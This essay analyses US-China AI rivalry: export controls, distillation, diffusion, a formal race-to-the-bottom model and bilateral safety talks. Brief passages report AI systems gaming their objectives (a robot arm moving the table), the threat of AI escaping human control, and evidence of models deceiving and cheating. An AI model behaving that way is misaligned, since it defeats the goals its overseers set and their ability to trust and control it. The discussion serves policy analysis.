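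Nayan Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Chhabra explained how close China was by accusing virtually all the leading Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic was closing accounts that helped them, "on the order of millions of accounts per week". Chhabra said the American lead might have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, which by his reckoning had cut it in half. Nobody can observe what the lead would have been otherwise. Anthropic knows more than outsiders about how its models are used, but it competes with the companies it accuses and would benefit from the tighter export controls it was asking for.

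### Denying China chips

Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of the controls, gave the fullest defence of them at the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024). He described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", a phrase associated with Jake Sullivan. He said the controls covered a handful of chips suited to training large AI models and the machines that can make such chips, while the vast majority of chips could go to China without a licence. He argued that restricting the machines mattered as much as restricting the chips, because China had the engineers and the money to produce its own chips if it could get the machines.

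Estevez did not expect the export controls to hold China back forever. Huawei was already making an AI chip, the Ascend 910B, that he rated slightly below Nvidia's older A100, though it was doing so by "brute force", at a cost that only a subsidised company could bear. He conceded that the controls reduced American companies' revenue and were part of the reason China was replacing American products, but he thought the long-term security gain was worth it. His bureau's budget had been flat since 2010, and he wanted another $75 million a year, plus $100 million for a computer system that could search the bureau's licences.

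Schmidt said the policy could work because Washington had found a control point that China could not copy, the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. He said that ordinary chips and software offered no such control point. The models that Chinese companies released over the next two years support his point about software. Schmidt had a stake in the policy, having chaired the commission that recommended the chip restrictions in 2021. He cited Nvidia's enormous market value as proof that the controls did not harm American business, but agreed when Manuel pointed out that the complaint came from the equipment makers.

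Manuel said a country can win a race by hobbling its opponent or by running faster, and she preferred running faster. Congress had authorised $175 billion for basic science in 2022 but had not appropriated much of it. She also wanted to keep the restricted list narrow, and saw no security concern in selling China food, coffee or running shoes. That view suits her work as a consultant to American companies, but it also follows from her argument, since broad restrictions would cost the United States income without slowing Chinese AI.

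Manuel drew the line at selling H200 chips to China, which she called a mistake at the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2025), held in Washington two days after President Trump announced the sales. The moderator, Steve Clemons, raised the counterargument that Chinese companies which build on American chips will come to depend on them instead of Huawei's. Manuel replied that the Chinese were "racing as fast as they can to catch up" and would take the chips in the meantime. The disagreement depends on whether sales would weaken China's own chip industry. Estevez's concession that controls had encouraged China to find substitutes suggests that sales might, a little. But he also thought Beijing wanted its own industry anyway. If so, selling the H200 would give China computing power now in return for a dependence it was working to end.

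Manuel said the Biden administration had gone "a little far" in denying technology to China, and that the United States and its allies should withhold only choke-point technologies, such as the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Stephen Biegun, a former deputy secretary of state, said at the same Washington event that the United States should concentrate on its own performance. At the 2024 Forum, when he was an executive at Boeing, which sells airliners to China, he had made a different argument for restraint. He said that interdependence gives a country reasons not to attack, and that policymakers on both sides who favoured complete decoupling underestimated its dangers.

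Elizabeth Economy sat on the July 2026 China panel with Burns, Chhabra and Robert Thomson of News Corp. She said the Trump administration had taken the political contest with China "off the table", according to the Aspen Security Forum's *2026 ASF* (2026) recap of the second day. She still saw fierce competition in technology, economics and security. Seth reports that Congress was preparing new limits on chips and chipmaking equipment that same week.

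### Spreading American technology, and what allies must do

Talal Al Kaissi argued for diffusion abroad at the 2026 Forum. He compared AI to a sport in which a team needs both offence and defence, according to the Aspen Security Forum's recap of the third day, *2026 ASF* (2026). Export controls are the defence. "Going on the offense means diffusion", he said, with the right safeguards and controls. Al Kaissi is an executive at G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and runs its subsidiary Core42. He tells Americans that they will win by exporting, and his company is a customer for those exports. Companies like his need American permission to buy the best American chips. A week later, Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2026) linked to an article in which Core42 welcomed Washington's decision to raise the UAE's export status.

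His argument differs from Walker's, though the two are easy to confuse. Walker wants Americans to use more AI, which the export controls do not prevent. A panellist at the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* session in 2025 described separate races to build the most advanced models, to have the world use American AI, and to adopt AI at home. The panellist feared that the United States could win the first two and still suffer a "strategic surprise" by adopting AI too slowly.

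David Petraeus made that argument about the armed forces. Ukraine's commander had told him that Ukrainian forces used almost 7,000 drones in a single day, and Petraeus wanted the Pentagon to move from a few expensive ships and aircraft to very large numbers of unmanned systems, increasingly steered by algorithms. He blamed contractors, Congress and the military's own habits for the delay. More export controls would remove none of those obstacles. As a partner at the investment firm KKR, Petraeus also has a professional interest in where defence money goes, though retired generals have long made the same complaint.

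Spreading American technology abroad does conflict with denying it to China. A chip sold to a data centre in the Gulf or South-East Asia can end up serving a Chinese customer, which is why the November 2026 rule covers remote use and diversion. Anyone who can get an account can also distil a model that is offered worldwide. The American government has worried about its own companies' exports too. A video published with Zimmermann's article covered the government's decision to lift export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards. Al Kaissi's argument therefore depends mostly on the "right safeguards", which must keep American exports from helping China without being so strict that foreign customers look elsewhere.

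The two strategies require different things of allies. Denial requires Japan, the Netherlands and others to give up sales and risk Chinese retaliation. Estevez said that these governments believed the United States could absorb more retaliation than they could, and that they were "probably right". Biegun noted that controls do not help American companies if European, Japanese or Korean rivals fill the gap, and warned that tariffs on every trading partner would make those partners harder to recruit. Burns wanted the United States to compete over frontier technology through NATO and its Asian alliances. In remarks quoted in Russia Matters' *Nicholas Burns at Aspen Security Forum* (2026), he said that dealing with China or Russia "one-on-one" would reduce American leverage.

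Diffusion depends on allies buying American technology, which they do not always want to do. Biegun recalled proposing a larger transatlantic technology market to European executives, who answered that they did not want American companies to conquer theirs. At the 2026 Forum, Lisa Monaco of Microsoft, which sells cloud services to governments, said many countries were turning inward over "the question of sovereignty". Chinese open-weight models have an advantage with such customers because a government can run one on its own computers, and no company or foreign ministry can later switch it off. American companies could also release open-weight models, but those models would be available in China too.

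## The case for cooperating with China on AI safety, and the replies

Most ASG authors argue about how to compete with China in AI. Other writers object to treating AI as a race at all, because they think racing makes a disaster more likely whichever country is ahead. They criticize Washington in general, and none of the better-known critics appears to have named the ASG. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* complains that a zero-sum view of AI has taken hold among "policymakers and most think tanks". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* comes closer, since it discusses Jason Matheny, who wrote a chapter of the ASG's 2019 book, and Tarun Chhabra, who spoke on its 2026 China panel.

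The criticism therefore applies to the ASG only where its authors use the race framing. Burns used it when he wrote that either country might "race ahead". Manuel has used it on stage, and according to the headline of an interview with her, CISAC's *Former U.S. Diplomat*, she said that the United States must "catch up" to China on AI. The criticism does not apply to Summers, who warned against shutting China out, or to two contributors to the ASG's collections who made much the same argument as the critics.

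### Clark and Bengio

Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, wrote the chapter on AI in the 2019 book edited by Bitounis and Price. He began with an old, perhaps apocryphal, story about an intelligence agency that trained a system to recognise different countries' tanks in satellite images. The system was 99.99% accurate in testing but worse than a coin flip in use. The photographs of one country's tanks all showed cloud and snow, so the system had learned to classify the weather. OpenAI had seen a similar failure. Its researchers trained a simulated robot arm to move a hockey puck to a certain point on a table, but the arm learned to move the table instead, which they fixed by making the table weigh 200 tons.

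Clark expected such failures to become more likely and harder to foresee as AI systems carried out longer sequences of actions. He wrote that a government that feels it is in a "non-collaborative race" has an incentive to cut corners on reliability, because deploying first may bring a strategic advantage. He asked what an "AI-Chernobyl" might look like, years before Manuel made the same comparison.

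He proposed that the United States fund research on making AI safe and predictable, then share many of the resulting techniques worldwide. This would give Washington something to work on with other governments, including hostile ones, and might later lead to "safety-first" agreements with inspections, like those for nuclear technology. The plan that Manuel, Singh and Paine published a year later was more cautious and left norms for safe AI to a group of allies.

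Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has since become one of the strongest supporters of chip controls. In June 2025 he told a House committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI but that winning without safety would not be enough, and he asked for stronger controls. This is partly consistent with the 2019 chapter, which recommended sharing safety techniques, not chips, and already identified computing power as what would drive AI forward. But the order of priorities has changed. Clark once wanted cooperation to make a race less likely, and Anthropic now wants the United States to stay ahead in the race.

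Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wrote the fullest statement of the problem in the 2024 collection. Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, separates four threats from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities:

- adversaries could use it for attacks;
- it could damage democracy, for example through mass persuasion;
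- whoever controls the first superhuman system could gain power that nobody can check;
- the system itself could escape human control.

Bengio mainly argues that a remedy for one threat can worsen another. Developing advanced AI before China does might help with the first threat, but haste would increase the other three. He calls this "a race where everyone could lose". He still opposes making the technology open to all, and would put the most advanced work under much tighter government control. He also suggests a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries under multilateral governance.

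In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio says some concerns were "only theoretical until this year", but leading models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. This evidence makes the fourth threat more credible, but it does not show that an agreement with China would reduce it.

### A model of the race

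*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford University, formally models the worry about cutting corners. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

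Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can still win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is then worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team will therefore cut its own safety to win whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the safest choice with which the leader can still win is:

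s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 20%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises it to 40%, so both sides of the argument over China can cite this model. Supporters of cooperation want to reduce enmity, while supporters of export controls want to increase the lead and reply to Clark that a country comfortably ahead can be careful without falling behind.

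That reply is weaker if the lead is measured between companies rather than countries. The model has a single leader, but several American companies compete at the frontier, and each has to worry about its American rivals as well as China. The lead of six to nine months that Chhabra claimed over China does little for safety if the second American company is only weeks behind the first. The American companies would need some way to slow down together. Mandatory testing of the kind Manuel proposed might help a little, since it would apply to all of them.

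The model also shows that teams can take fewer precautions when they know more about their capabilities, which is awkward for people who favour talks. Suppose there is complete enmity between two teams, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of one half. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety averages only one third, because teams that find themselves close together cut their precautions. Yet Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommend talks partly because they would reveal China's progress and weaknesses. Such knowledge could calm a government that had overestimated its rival, but it could also alarm one that had felt safe.

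This is a simple model, with one race, one winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. It also assumes that everyone understands the danger, and experience from real talks suggests that this assumption matters. Chris Meserole helped start a dialogue on AI between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), he says that if each side believes the other doesn't understand how AI fails, each has a reason to drop its own safeguards. Early in the dialogue, the two teams exchanged memos describing those failures, which Meserole thinks weakened the case for rushing military systems into service. Telling a rival about risks is much easier to defend than telling it about one's capabilities.

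### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. He worries that talk of a race could create one, since Beijing may respond to what it hears from Washington. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that the Communist Party regards AI as one of many tools for governing. Dong Ting of Tsinghua told a Brookings audience that many Chinese researchers and companies focused on practical applications and were more cautious about claims that machines would match general human intelligence.

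This evidence is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was working towards artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek has also described human-level AI as its goal. An American planner could add that China's intentions matter less when its models are only months behind, because a government can change its aims faster than it can build an industry. That is a fair reason to watch China closely and keep a lead, but it does not justify the belief that Beijing is already in an all-out race and would refuse to discuss safety.

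Domestically, the idea of a race with China also benefits companies that would rather not be regulated, whether or not the idea is true. According to Responsible Statecraft, advertisements from the American Edge Project, which Meta funded, called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that in May 2026 allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scholars.

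### What rivals can share

The main objection to Clark's proposal is that a country that gives away its safety techniques may be giving away capability too. His tank story also illustrates this. A detector that works in any weather is more predictable, as he wanted, but it is also a better weapon. Training on human feedback is a more recent example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it helped turn language models into successful products.

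Bengio accepts that everyone would benefit if governments shared ways of evaluating risks and building safeguards. But a system has to be good at prediction to foresee harm and prevent it, and sharing that part of the research would increase all four threats.

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examine whether joint projects would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They think the most suitable areas are shared protocols for working safely and methods for verifying what others are doing with AI. By this standard, two governments could compare how they organise tests before a model's release, but they should be far more careful about exchanging the tests themselves if they include questions about, say, how to make a pathogen more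 infectious.

Clark's proposal therefore holds only in a narrower form. Rivals can share some safety work at low risk, but someone must first decide which work that is, and the decision will probably be harder for techniques that are more useful for controlling advanced systems.

### The problem of verification

An agreement to limit AI would need some way to detect cheating. Matheny explained in the 2019 book that this is difficult because a computer doing ordinary science looks much like one breaking military codes, and because commercial and military programmes use the same technology. Clark added that software is inherently hard to track. Bengio wrote in 2024 that no reliable method of verifying an AI treaty existed, and he doubted that governments would sign a treaty without one.

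He suggested starting with hardware. Training an advanced model takes a great many specialised chips, which few companies can make, so designers could build in features that report or limit how people use them. Export controls help preserve this bottleneck, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, as Estevez conceded, and those would lack any features American designers had added. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, there is still time to negotiate a scheme, but Beijing would have to agree to include Chinese chips.

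Some agreements need little or no verification because each side has its own reasons to do what they require, such as warning the other of an accident or keeping a machine from starting a nuclear war. The two governments have so far made agreements of this kind.

### The record of unofficial talks

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue held eleven rounds between October 2019 and January 2025, with money from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. At the start, the two teams found that they used terms such as "meaningful human control" differently, so they wrote a glossary, which they published in August 2024. They also played war games about AI accidents. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, took care that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Players from both countries sometimes sat on the same team.

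Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side, said the participants had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. The United States had already adopted it in 2022, so only China's acceptance was new. The dialogue did not necessarily cause that acceptance, since others had also been asking Beijing for it. But the dialogue at least gave Chinese specialists a place to discuss the idea before their government was ready to.

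Qian Xiao of Tsinghua was more guarded. She said the talks had achieved their original aims, but political tension had limited their progress and new sanctions made each round harder. Her colleague Lu Chuanying compared AI with cyberspace, where states agree on good behaviour, cannot verify it and end up accusing one another. He thought AI safety was more promising because it is more technical and nobody wants to lose control of the systems.

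Aspen Digital, an Aspen Institute programme separate from the ASG, has also published a case for such exchanges. In October 2024 it and Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, gathered more than fifty policy specialists in London and Washington. Its February 2025 report, *Strategic Reorientation on A.I. Competition with China*, warns that a "winner-take-all approach can preclude international cooperation". Some participants with experience of nuclear disarmament feared that military competition would obstruct AI governance as it had obstructed nuclear safety. The report recommends exchanges led by scientists, who may find it easier to keep politics out.

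The report doesn't reject competition, however. The Washington participants asked what would make the contest "a race worth winning", and they wanted the United States to outlast authoritarian rivals by improving job training, privacy law and access to computing. Manuel and Walker could accept most of those proposals. Because the report is an account of invited discussions held under the Chatham House rule, it shows what some specialists thought but doesn't test whether scientific exchanges work.

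### Official talks, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England | Both countries sign a general declaration on AI risks |
| May 2024 | Government talks in Geneva | No agreement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | New round of AI safety talks agreed |
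| September 2026 | Officials in New York, then Trump and Xi in Washington | Regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans to be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Sceptics of these talks say, with some evidence, that China uses them for other purposes. In Geneva the American delegation, which Chhabra helped to lead, raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation complained about American technology restrictions. Two months later Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident channel would be least useful if Beijing suspended or ignored it during a crisis.

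In September 2026 the Americans tried to avoid the first of these problems. Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even so, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) places the exchanges within trade consultations, where negotiators commonly exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another. The United States also has other aims, including the insight into Chinese AI that the former officials Chow cites wanted.

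*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of the dialogue and the channel, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Clark had proposed something similar seven years earlier. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

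The Shenzhen understanding is even vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it will work. Bessent gave two different descriptions of it on television, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chooses its own target would break the first rule but not the second. The difference matters because both countries' armed forces want large numbers of such weapons.

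### Controls and talks together

The Commerce Department issued its latest chip rule on November 16, 2026. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and still reached their understanding on military AI. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. New controls evidently do not rule out every agreement, although Qian's experience suggests they make some harder.

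Some supporters of competition think talks help the United States compete. In ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, argues that managing the rivalry shows allies that the United States is responsible and that they can safely join its strategy. That matters for export controls, which need allied support. Allison also supports both competition and talks. In October 2023, he and Henry Kissinger called in *Foreign Affairs* for the United States and China to begin talks on AI arms control, without asking Washington to stop competing.

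The two approaches conflict when safety would require the leading country to slow down. An incident channel doesn't weaken either side's position, and sharing test procedures weakens it very little. A limit on training more powerful systems, which Bengio's treaty might include, would weaken the United States' position most because it is ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi would have to accept inspection of Chinese data centres, and neither government has publicly offered the other anything like that.
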